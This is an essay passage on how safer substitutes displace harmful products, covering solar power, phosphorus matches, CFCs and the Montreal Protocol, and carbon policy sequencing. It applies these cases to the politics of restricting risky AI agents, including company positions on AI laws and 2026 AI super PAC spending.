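In electricity, the safer product has grown fast enough to stop the growth of the dangerous one. Solar generation rose by 30 per cent in 2025, to 2,778 terawatt hours. Coal generation fell by 0.6 per cent, and fossil generation as a whole by 0.2 per cent. Renewables produced more electricity than coal for the first time in about a century. Ember attributes the fall in fossil generation to a lasting shift towards clean power, whereas earlier falls came from economic crises and other one-off shocks (Lempriere, 2026, *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*).

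One year is not much evidence of a lasting shift. Fossil generation fell by 56 terawatt hours in China and 52 in India, but rose by about 70 in the rest of the world. India also had a good year for hydropower and unusually slow growth in demand. The Energy Institute (2026), a professional body, reported that coal-fired generation rose by 13 per cent in the United States. Gas prices had gone up by half, and power companies went back to coal plants they still had. A displaced product can return quickly if nobody has dismantled it, and so could old AI agents that a laboratory kept in reserve.

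The little evidence from 2026 agrees with Ember's figures. Leahy (2026) reports in *Clean Energy is Now the World's Preferred Source of New Energy* that wind and solar generated 531 terawatt hours in April, compared with 477 from gas. Five years earlier, wind and solar generated 245, while gas generated as much as it does now. April is a favourable month for wind and solar, because spring in the northern hemisphere brings plenty of sun and wind and little need for heating or cooling.

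Electricity is only part of the energy people use, and there is less sign of replacement in the rest. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) shows that fossil fuels supplied 86 per cent of the world's energy in 2025. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy*, point out that this share was the lowest on record, yet the world used more coal, oil and gas than ever. Coal use was 2.8 per cent above its 2014 level, which had once looked like a peak. Over the past decade, wind and solar grew fivefold, while coal grew by 6 per cent, oil by 9 per cent and gas by 21 per cent. Carbon dioxide emissions from energy rose by 1.1 per cent in 2025.

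The opening example fits this situation fairly well. According to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the supply of oil, gas and coal grew by 6 exajoules (an exajoule is about 278 terawatt hours). Wind and solar added about 3 exajoules of electricity. Because power plants waste roughly two-thirds of the energy in their fuel, producing that electricity from fossil fuels would have taken up to 9 exajoules. If people would have used as much electricity anyway, fossil fuel use would have grown by up to about 15 exajoules without the new wind and solar power, instead of 6.

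Oil has so far been harder to displace. Electric vehicles saved 1.8 million barrels a day in 2025, according to Lempriere, but the world used 103 million. New electric vehicles that year saved 0.5 million barrels a day, less than half the growth in oil use.

### World energy or European electricity

In the 2025 forum exchange, Gietelink Oldenziel argued that solar power had not yet made a noticeable difference to world energy use, since it supplied only about 2 per cent of it. Habryka answered that renewables had reached about 40 per cent, but his figure was for electricity in the European Union.

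Gietelink Oldenziel is still right by the measure he used. Solar output in 2025 was about 10 exajoules out of a little more than 600, or 1.7 per cent. But this measure understates solar's contribution, because it counts all the energy in coal, including what is lost as heat, and only the electricity from solar panels. If one counts the fuel that solar power saves rather than the electricity it produces, its share is about 4 or 5 per cent.

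Habryka's case is strong for Europe. Ember's *European Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that wind and solar generated more of the EU's electricity than fossil fuels did in 2025. This shows that displacement can be substantial in one sector when governments support it. But generating Europe's electricity accounts for a small part of the world's fossil fuel use, and energy emissions across Europe as a whole rose by 0.5 per cent that year.

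Total world use is the better measure of harm, because carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever people emit it. By that measure, solar has slowed the growth of the harm but has not yet reversed it. Habryka also predicted that solar and batteries would replace much of fossil fuel production in the long run, and here the evidence has moved in his favour. Gietelink Oldenziel had doubted that solar could fully replace fossil fuels, because the sun does not always shine. Ember reports that battery costs fell by 20 per cent in 2024 and a further 45 per cent in 2025. The batteries installed in 2025 could move 14 per cent of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours, and more than half in Chile and Australia. In the model's terms, batteries raise the elasticity of substitution that Wiskich expected to fall.

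### Why solar power became cheap

Gietelink Oldenziel also doubted that subsidies, rather than general technical progress, had made solar competitive.

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, studied why the inflation-adjusted cost of a solar module fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012. They wrote an equation for the cost of a module based on measurable quantities, such as the amount of silicon, the size of the factory and the module's efficiency (the share of sunlight it turns into electricity), and calculated how much of the fall came from each. Efficiency rose from 8 to 15.2 per cent, which would nearly halve the cost per watt by itself. This accounted for 23 per cent of the total fall, more than any other single change.

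Next they grouped these changes by cause. Public and private research accounted for 59 per cent of the fall, larger factories and bulk buying for 22 per cent, and learning from routine production for 7 per cent. Progress in other industries, such as computer chips, accounted for at most 23 per cent, a figure that overlaps with the others. This upper limit comes closest to measuring Gietelink Oldenziel's general technical progress, and it is too small to explain most of the fall.

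Kavlak and colleagues credit about 60 per cent to policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity. They reach this figure by adding the gains from larger factories and routine production to half the gains from research. They assume half because companies and governments have spent similar amounts on clean energy research. If private research had achieved nothing, the figure would be about a third.

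A more serious problem is that the 60 per cent attributed to policy includes the effect of solar panels that people would have bought without a subsidy, for calculators or for houses far from the grid. But even if policy were responsible for only half of the market's contribution, that would be about 30 per cent of the fall in cost. Publicly funded research would account for about another 30 per cent, so deliberate policy would still explain more than half of the fall.

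The details are less certain than the overall result. Gregory Nemet had earlier attributed 46 per cent of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed only 8 per cent to them. Kavlak and colleagues included materials that Nemet left out and assumed that factory size affects a smaller part of the cost.

Nemet's own history, *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, also gives governments much of the credit for funding research and subsidising the first markets. American programmes developed the technology. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994, and the cost of installing them fell by more than 65 per cent over the next decade, according to the research group MacroPolo. In 2000, Germany passed a law that guaranteed high prices to anyone who supplied solar electricity. It spent more than $200 billion on this support, which gave manufacturers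 a reason to build large factories and machines designed to make solar panels. Chinese companies then expanded production enormously.

These governments were not all trying to prevent climate change. MacroPolo lists energy security, distrust of nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster, and environmentalism among Germany's motives. Solar is still a much better example of deliberate steering than plastic billiard balls. Governments began paying for it when it was nowhere near competitive and continued for decades, and it is now often cheaper than the alternatives.

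Safer AI would have a harder time repeating this. The cost of solar modules fell by about 10 per cent a year between 1980 and 2012, which was enough because the cost of fossil power was not falling nearly as fast. Ordinary AI is getting about 13 times cheaper each year, so a subsidised rival whose cost fell only as fast as that of solar modules would fall further behind. It could catch up only if it shared most of the progress in ordinary AI or if a law slowed that progress.

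## How a substitute turned producers in favour of a ban: matches and refrigerants

Companies that sell a harmful product usually fight any law against it, and they tend to be better organised than the people it harms. The strategy is much more likely to work if a substitute can lead some of these companies to support the law. This happened with matches in the early twentieth century and with CFCs in the 1980s.

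### When a ban pays

A company gains from a ban if:

profit from the substitute under the ban > profit from the dangerous version without the ban

Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year from the dangerous version. The first has developed a substitute that earns almost nothing now, because buyers prefer the cheaper dangerous version, but would earn 15 a year under a ban. The second has no substitute and would earn 0 under a ban. The first therefore lobbies for the ban and the second against it.

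The first company's profit of 15 depends on having few competitors. If ten companies could make the substitute, competition might reduce that profit to 6, and the first company would oppose the ban too. But every company would still have something to sell, so the opposition would be weaker.

A company may also support a rule that lowers its profit if it expects something worse without it. Suppose a company earns 10 today and would earn 8 under a worldwide ban. It believes that if it fights the worldwide ban, there is a 60 per cent chance of a ban in its own country alone. Foreign rivals would then take its export markets, and its profit would fall to 4. Otherwise, its profit would stay at 10. Its expected profit from fighting is therefore 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, which is less than the 8 it would earn under the worldwide ban.

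Producers can have reason to support a ban even when the substitute is expensive. Buyers left to themselves choose the safer product only if it costs little more, but a producer may do very well from an expensive substitute once the law has removed the alternative. The profit condition is therefore most useful to the middle version of the strategy, in which the safer product is somewhat worse.

### White phosphorus matches

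In 1830 the French chemist Charles Sauria made a match with white phosphorus, which removed the unpleasant smell of earlier matches. People could light it on almost any rough surface, and it sold very well. But the phosphorus poisoned the workers who made the matches. The Diamond Match Company's own history, excerpted in *The Tortured History of the Match* (2009), describes small, badly run factories in the 1870s where workers' clothes and breath glowed in the dark. The disease, which became known as phossy jaw, began in a decayed tooth, spread to the other teeth and the jawbone, and eventually killed the worker.

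Factory workers suffered the worst harm, so a household had little selfish reason to pay more for a safer match. Users faced some danger too, since children sucked the matches and one pack contained enough phosphorus to kill a person.

Swedish manufacturers were selling safety matches by the 1850s. These use a much less toxic form of phosphorus, on the side of the box, and light only when struck there. Many people preferred white phosphorus matches because they could strike them anywhere, and white phosphorus was cheap. In 1891 the Salvation Army opened a London factory that made safety matches and paid better wages, but its matches cost more, and it gave up the business ten years later. Finland and Denmark banned white phosphorus matches in the 1870s, when the safety match was the main alternative, but most other countries did not.

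In the late 1890s two chemists at France's state match monopoly, Henri Sévène and Emile Cahen, developed a match that used phosphorus sesquisulfide. It lit on any rough surface and did not cause phossy jaw. The monopoly had good reason to want it, because its workers had been striking over the disease and claiming compensation. In 1906 seven European countries signed the Bern Convention, agreeing to prohibit the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Britain joined two years later.

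The United States stayed out. In 1909 a group of reformers, the American Association for Labor Legislation, began a campaign against the matches. *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss, 1994) found that nearly all the interested parties supported abolishing them by law. The obstacle was the federal system. No state wanted to act first and risk losing its match factories to its neighbours, and most lawyers thought that Congress had no power to regulate factory work directly.

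Match companies had a similar problem. Suppose a company earns 10 from matches made with poisonous white phosphorus. If it alone switches to a safer substitute, its costs go up, its rivals undercut it and it earns 7. If every company has to switch, it can pass the extra cost on to customers, it no longer has sick workers, and it earns 11. The company will therefore sincerely support a ban while it continues to make white phosphorus matches.

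This reasoning applied only to companies that could legally make the new match. Diamond, the largest American producer, owned the US patent on it, and opponents of a ban objected that it would give Diamond a monopoly. In January 1911, after President Taft had appealed to the company, Diamond gave up the patent and let anyone make the match. In April 1912, Congress passed a law that prohibited the import and export of white phosphorus matches and taxed them at two cents per hundred, which was high enough to end the trade.

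Diamond's decision to give up its patent does not fit the profit condition very well, because the patent would have made a ban so profitable for the company. Diamond may have been protecting its reputation, or trying to avoid the attention of a government that was breaking up other dominant firms. As the largest producer, it could expect to keep most of its customers, so it probably gave up less than it seemed to. But the decision removed the strongest argument against the law, because Diamond's rivals would now have matches they could sell under a ban.

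### Why the second substitute succeeded

The sesquisulfide match did the same job as the dangerous one, and customers could switch to it without changing their habits or carrying a particular box. With this substitute available, a ban threatened only one of the manufacturers' ingredients, not their whole business.

An almost perfect substitute made the ban easy to accept, but the ban was still necessary. American companies were selling white phosphorus matches more than ten years after Sévène and Cahen's invention, and Diamond itself seems to have started making the new kind only around 1910.

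The sesquisulfide match is almost the example Gietelink Oldenziel asked for in the 2025 forum exchange. The only difference is that he wanted a new design principle, and this was an ordinary strike-anywhere match with a different phosphorus compound. The safety match did use a new principle, but in most countries it failed to displace the dangerous match for half a century. This suggests that a modified version of today's AI agents would win over producers more easily than a completely new kind of system.

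### DuPont and the ozone layer

CFCs themselves began as a safer product. Chemists working for General Motors first made them as refrigerants in 1928, and commercial production followed in the 1930s. They were cheap and, unlike earlier refrigerants, neither toxic nor flammable. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, in insulating foam and for cleaning electronic parts. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that by the mid-1970s the American chemical company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

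In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine breaks down ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Because the chlorine survives the reaction, a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat. Meanwhile it helped pay for research, asked legislators to wait two or three years, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Greenpeace's critical account, *Du Pont*, quotes the company's chairman in 1975 as calling the ozone-depletion theory "a science fiction tale".

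Manufacturers dropped CFCs from spray cans first. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them, and other large companies followed. Federal agencies proposed a ban on most CFC spray cans in 1977 and issued the final rules in 1978. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants were already available and cheap, so this case follows the strategy closely. Customers moved to these substitutes, and regulation then restricted the companies that still used CFCs.

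The ban hurt DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the world market because of it, while European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans. American factories now had too much capacity, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs did not rise for more than a decade. DuPont had learned that a national ban could help its foreign competitors, and its CFC business was no longer very profitable.

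### Why the research stopped and started

Substitutes were harder to find for refrigerators and air conditioners, which needed a fluid that behaved much like a CFC. By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several candidates, but each was either too toxic or too expensive. According to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, the company identified the most important candidate, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980.

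DuPont then stopped funding research on substitutes. New studies had cut the predicted ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent, and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". In terms of the profit condition, the substitute was worth almost nothing without a ban, and a ban had become unlikely.

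A lawsuit and a scientific discovery made regulation likely again. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had formally found in 1980 that CFCs from refrigerators and other products endangered the public, which obliged it to act. When it did not, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, a campaigner's account, says the settlement required the EPA to decide on American production by 1986. Then in 1985 British scientists discovered that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted such a fast loss, and a "hole" alarmed the public much more than a gradual decline had.

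In June 1986 two DuPont scientists reviewed the evidence and concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. That September the company came out in favour of an international limit. Maxwell and Briscoe regard this as the turning point and think profit was a major reason for it.

DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs. The substitutes were difficult to make and required factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies could compete. A company that sold a third as much at seven times the price would more than double its revenue. DuPont's customers were unlikely to resist strongly, because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of their products. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFC, a tenfold price increase would add $18, or less than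 4 per cent. Customers cared more about keeping their existing equipment running than about the price.

DuPont also wanted to avoid stricter American regulation, which would have repeated its experience with spray cans. It preferred an international agreement, but its support depended on assurances that European companies would not gain an advantage.

### From a 50 per cent cut to a phase-out

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, which made staying out expensive. DuPont supported the treaty but maintained that the science did not justify an immediate reduction.

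The evidence soon became much stronger. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica linked the hole to chlorine, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent in the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Less than a week later, DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs completely.

A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision during that week. This may well be true, but the company had settled the financial question two years earlier. ICI, a competitor, said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs had argued internally that the company should announce first and get most of the public credit.

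In 1990 governments agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000 and to create a fund to help developing countries. They strengthened the treaty again in Copenhagen in 1992. CFC production and use fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade of the original agreement.

DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for a chemical substitute, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall profits from the shrinking supply of CFCs and set limits on HCFCs, substitutes that still damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40 per cent of future demand with HCFCs, and it argued against restricting them. A producer that supports one ban can therefore oppose a later one on its own substitute.

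The ozone layer is recovering, though slowly, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. In the 2022 international assessment, scientists projected that under current policies ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

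The size of the ozone hole varies a lot from year to year with the weather. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. At its worst, 36.7 million tonnes of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, which the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency attributes to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica (NOAA, 2026). It covered an average of 25 million square kilometres during the peak season, and one of the scientists involved estimated that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the pollution levels of 2000.

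The treaty still lets companies use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, an exemption that now looks like a mistake. Negotiators allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from these uses are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay from these emissions and space debris at up to a decade.

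### Testing the effect of the treaty

Many accounts say the Montreal Protocol succeeded because substitutes were ready. Dugoua (2023) tested this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* by searching patents and scientific articles for the 14 chemicals that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, including under their many alternative names. She found 3,270 American patents and 1,926 articles, few of them from before the protocol was signed in 1987.

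Chemical research might have been growing anyway, so she needed a comparison. She used hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. From these she chose 28 whose numbers had followed the most similar trend before 1987. The estimated effect of the treaty is then:

(change in mentions of CFC substitutes) − (change in mentions of the comparison chemicals)

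Dugoua's second method treats all the substitutes as one chemical and compares it with a weighted average of air pollutants. The weights make this average match the substitutes as closely as possible before the treaty.

| Method | Extra patents a year | Extra articles a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each substitute counted separately | 21 per substitute (almost 400%) | 13 per substitute (over 500%) |
| All substitutes counted together | 84 in total (135%) | 49 in total (177%) |

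The first method counts a patent several times if it mentions several substitutes, as about 40 per cent of the patents do. The lower figures are therefore probably a better guide to the total amount of new research. Even by those figures, patenting more than doubled.

Dugoua found that the monthly number of patents on substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was agreed in September 1987, and that most of the patents from DuPont and its rival Allied came after 1989. This suggests that companies had not finished the work earlier and kept it secret until a treaty made it valuable, since they would then have rushed to file before a competitor could. DuPont and Allied did file some important patents within weeks of the agreement, so they had a head start on part of the technology. But 87 per cent of the 566 companies that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before.

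The comparison with air pollutants cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the news about ozone. The evidence against CFCs became much stronger in 1988, just before the increase in patents. Consumer pressure is an unlikely explanation for the increase, because Dugoua found a similar rise for substitutes with purely industrial uses, which consumers never see. But the same news could have led companies to expect stricter national laws even without a treaty. Her estimate also includes the effects of the later amendments and the laws that carried them out. It is therefore strong evidence that the prospect of regulation increased research, but weaker evidence about the effect of the 1987 agreement alone.

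### Which came first

On one reading, the substitutes made the treaty possible. Dialogue Earth points to DuPont's early patent and argues that the company backed regulation because of a business opportunity that would not have existed without the substitutes. Chemists had known many of these substitutes since the 1930s, and one of them, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production.

The other reading is that the prospect of regulation produced the substitutes. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the protocol was moving industry in directions "that two years earlier had been considered impossible". Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law and policy whose account Dugoua draws on, found that manufacturers ended their early research around 1981 because the substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and there was little sign of regulation.

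The two readings are partly about different things. In 1986 producers had a list of promising molecules and some idea of how to make them, but they still had to test the chemicals for toxicity, build factories, find suitable lubricants and adapt their customers' equipment. The list was enough to convince DuPont that it could profit from a ban, and industry's admission that substitutes were possible within five years greatly strengthened the case for a treaty. But the research had stopped when the threat of regulation faded and grew rapidly once regulation arrived, which is hard to explain if the substitutes were going to reach the market anyway.

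The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth for refrigerants, while the first fits spray cans and matches. For refrigerants, the Montreal Protocol was somewhat like a technology-forcing rule. For AI, this means that a safer design might change companies' political position before it is ready to sell, as long as they believe that they could finish it and that a rule is coming.

Dugoua also explains how a modest first agreement can lead to a strict one. The cost of a stricter ban can fall after countries sign, so a treaty can achieve more than economic theory predicts. The theory is that countries sign only when the cost is low, so treaties should achieve little that countries would not have done anyway. Suppose a full ban is worth 60 to each country and costs 100, while a half ban is worth 30 and costs 20. Countries agree only to the half ban, because the second half is worth 30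 and would cost another 80. The half ban gives companies a reason to do research, which reduces the cost of the second half to 25, and countries then agree to that too. This matches the sequence from Montreal to London and Copenhagen fairly well.

### Which AI companies could gain from a ban

DuPont could afford to give up CFCs. In 1986 they brought in only 2.2 per cent of its revenue and employed 0.9 per cent of its staff, and the CFC business was mature and earned poor profits. Frontier models are nearly the whole business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the market for them is growing very fast. A ban on today's agents would meet the profit condition only if these companies could expect an enormous profit from the substitute. Google and Amazon are more like DuPont because they earn most of their money from other things, but they have invested much more in AI than DuPont had in CFCs.

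Customers would probably resist more as well. A tenfold increase in the price of refrigerant would raise the price of a refrigerator only slightly. A company that has handed much of its office work to AI agents would immediately notice a tenfold increase in their price or a reduction in their autonomy.

Whoever develops a safer design would also have to choose, as Diamond did with its patent, whether to share it. If one laboratory keeps the design to itself, it has a strong reason to lobby for a ban, and its rivals have an equally strong reason to oppose what they would call a monopoly. If a non-profit such as LawZero publishes everything, a ban would not ruin any company, but no company would gain much from it. The pressure for a ban would then have to come from others, as it did in the match campaign, which labour reformers led. DuPont kept its technology and still got the treaty it wanted,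 partly because several other large chemical companies could expect to develop their own substitutes.

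## Subsidy first and regulation later: carbon policy and AI politics

DuPont and Diamond were already large companies when a substitute gave them a reason to accept a ban. If no such company exists, a government can try to create one by subsidising a clean industry, hoping that the firms, workers and regions that come to depend on it will later support rules against its dirty competitor. Political scientists call this policy sequencing, and governments have tried it on the largest scale in climate policy.

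Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues (2015) argued in *Winning coalitions for climate policy* that support for green industry builds support for regulating carbon. In CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis?*, a University of California press release, Meckling said that coalitions for clean energy get stronger as green industries form or expand. He contrasted this with the common view that governments should start by pricing carbon, which means charging for each tonne of carbon dioxide through a tax or tradable permits.

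Suppose a carbon price would cost polluting companies 100 a year and earn clean companies 10. The polluters would probably defeat it. Now suppose that ten years of subsidies make the clean industry six times as large, so it would gain 60. Clean technology has also become cheaper, as solar power did, so the polluters could switch at a cost of 40. The companies that would gain from the carbon price now have more at stake than those that would lose.

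Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, named California and the European Union as leaders that had followed this path. But a growing clean industry may prefer more subsidies to a new rule. *The Decarbonization Bargain* describes how some carbon-intensive industries that could become clean have joined green groups in demanding public spending. This splits the opposition to climate policy, but industries that want public money may not support regulation.

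### Did carbon prices come last?

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, tested the idea on large economies. They recorded when 15 countries that had a national carbon price by the end of 2020 first used each of eight types of climate policy in six sectors. Carbon pricing came last in 12 of the 15 countries. If the order were random, it would have come last in about two.

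Linsenmeier and colleagues also gave each country a score from 0 to 48, with one point for every combination of policy type and sector it had already used. Countries scored 29.5 on average when they adopted a carbon price. The researchers then paired each adopter with a randomly chosen country that had no carbon price that year, and repeated this 1,000 times. The adopters scored about 11 points higher. Countries with higher scores also tended to start with a higher carbon price, but that result was less robust to leaving out individual countries.

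Linsenmeier and colleagues do not claim that the earlier policies caused the carbon prices. The link weakened when they allowed for national characteristics such as wealth and fossil fuel reserves, so part of it probably has a common cause. A government that already plans a carbon price may also bring in other policies to prepare for it. Five of the 15 countries got their price together through the EU's emissions trading system, so they are closer to one case than five. The study also leaves out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland because their policy records were incomplete. These countries pioneered carbon pricing, so they are the most likely to have broken the pattern.

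The results also don't quite support "subsidy first". Across all countries and sectors, the earliest type of policy was regulation, such as efficiency standards for appliances. Subsidies followed, and carbon prices came late. The score counts every type of policy equally, so it can't isolate the effect of subsidies. Several of the largest emitters also had no carbon price, even though they had reached the stage at which others adopted one.

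### The American reversal

The United States tried to build a constituency for clean energy through subsidies. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax incentives worth up to an estimated $730 billion over ten years. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* reports that 85 per cent of the investment and 68 per cent of the jobs were due to go to districts with Republican representatives. This was a deliberate attempt to make the law hard to repeal.

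Many observers expected the strategy to work. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leader to spare the energy tax credits, according to Brookings' *What will happen to the Inflation Reduction Act under a Republican trifecta*. Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act*, counted 32 who might oppose a full repeal. Semafor's *Congress is about to put Biden’s climate strategy to the test* said in early 2025 that most of the credits looked likely to survive for the time being.

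Congress ended many of them that July, in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. CSIS considered the bill essentially a full repeal for wind and solar power. Of the 20 districts due to receive the most investment from one manufacturing credit, 17 had Republican representatives, and The Spokesman-Review reported that all 17 voted for the bill. The final House vote was 218 to 214, so two changed votes would have defeated the bill.

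A Republican strategist told the newspaper that members thought they were better off backing the president's first big bill, even if their districts lost some jobs. Voters gave them little reason to think otherwise. A study described by Harvard FAS found that half of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats saw green projects as good for their local economy, but people had trouble working out who deserved the credit. The reversal extended from subsidies to regulation in February 2026, when the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars.

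This is strong evidence against relying on policy sequencing. An industry that cannot defend its own subsidies is unlikely to win a rule that imposes costs on others. But the industry had less than three years, whereas the countries in Linsenmeier and colleagues' study took 5 to 18 years on average to move from other policies to a carbon price. Many of the promised factories had not been built yet. The 2025 act also kept support for nuclear power, carbon capture and biofuels, which have closer ties to Republicans. The beneficiaries' existing influence with the party in power seems to matter, not only how much money they receive.

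### Europe's 2035 car rule

The EU reached the regulation stage, which the United States did not. In 2023 it agreed that new cars sold from 2035 must emit no carbon dioxide, which would in effect have ended sales of new petrol and diesel cars. Electric cars were already on sale as a substitute. The EU is now weakening the rule, nine years before it takes effect.

Clean Energy Wire's *Critics warn Franco-German EU car emissions deal would weaken domestic carmakers* (2026) describes how the EU's plans for cutting car emissions were weakened. In December 2025, after pressure from the industry and from Germany and Italy, the European Commission proposed a 90 per cent cut from 2021 levels instead of 100 per cent, with carmakers required to offset the rest, for example by using low-carbon European steel. In October 2026, France and Germany agreed to drop the offsets. Amelang's *France and Germany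 strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout* (2026) reports that France had supported Germany on cars in exchange for German support for "Buy European" rules.

The European Parliament's environment committee went further in November, voting 48 to 30 for a cut of 87.5 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). On 5 December, Ireland, which chairs the meetings of EU governments, circulated a draft with a 90 per cent cut. Income Magazine's *Statele membre UE sunt aproape de un acord privind noi norme climatice* reports that ambassadors were due to discuss it on 9 December. Governments and Parliament must still agree on a final text, so the 100 per cent rule remains law for now.

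The 90 per cent cut applies to the average across a company's new cars, so it stops short of a ban. If the rest of its new cars emitted nothing, a company could meet the target with 10 per cent of its sales in conventional cars that emit as much as the 2021 average. Alternatively, 30 per cent of its sales could be plug-in hybrids, if the official test counted each one at a third of that average.

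Germany argued for the change by saying that its carmakers need more time because they are struggling with Chinese competition and American tariffs. So the substitute had created companies that would gain from the ban, but many of them were in China, and European politicians had little reason to help them. German steelmakers did defend part of the rule. They objected to losing the offsets, which would have created a market for their low-carbon steel. Policy sequencing predicts this kind of support, but the steelmakers were defending the offsets rather than the ban.

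If a company in one country developed a safer AI system, governments elsewhere might likewise hesitate to ban the agents their own companies sell. A public design that any company could adopt would reduce this problem.

### Who would gain from a rule on AI

Most proposed AI laws require companies to take care in building and releasing their models. The strategy instead depends on a law that restricts a type of system, such as highly capable agents without strong safety guarantees. The same company can gain from the first kind of law and lose from the second.

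Anthropic is the clearest example. A law that requires companies to publish safety policies and test for dangerous abilities burdens it little, because it already does both, and may burden less careful rivals more. But Anthropic sells some of the most capable agents, so a restriction on such agents would threaten its main business. The restriction would also hurt OpenAI, Google and Meta, along with their investors and chip suppliers. It would probably hurt developers of open-weight models most, because they cannot control a model once they have released it.

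The likely winners are much smaller. They include makers of narrow tools, firms that test or audit AI systems, and LawZero, which has nothing to sell yet. None of the largest AI companies meets the profit condition that led DuPont to support a treaty.

The companies' positions on laws show a similar pattern. In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a very large model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 the state passed the milder Senate Bill 53, which is mostly about disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with European or federal standards instead. OpenAI,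 Google and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but Meta refused.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among its largest donors.

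Public First supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related non-profit, on condition that the money not go towards elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than 40 per cent of it for or against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores. He co-authored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost even though more was spent for him than against him. The winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so we can infer little from the result about how voters see regulation.

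After that race, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

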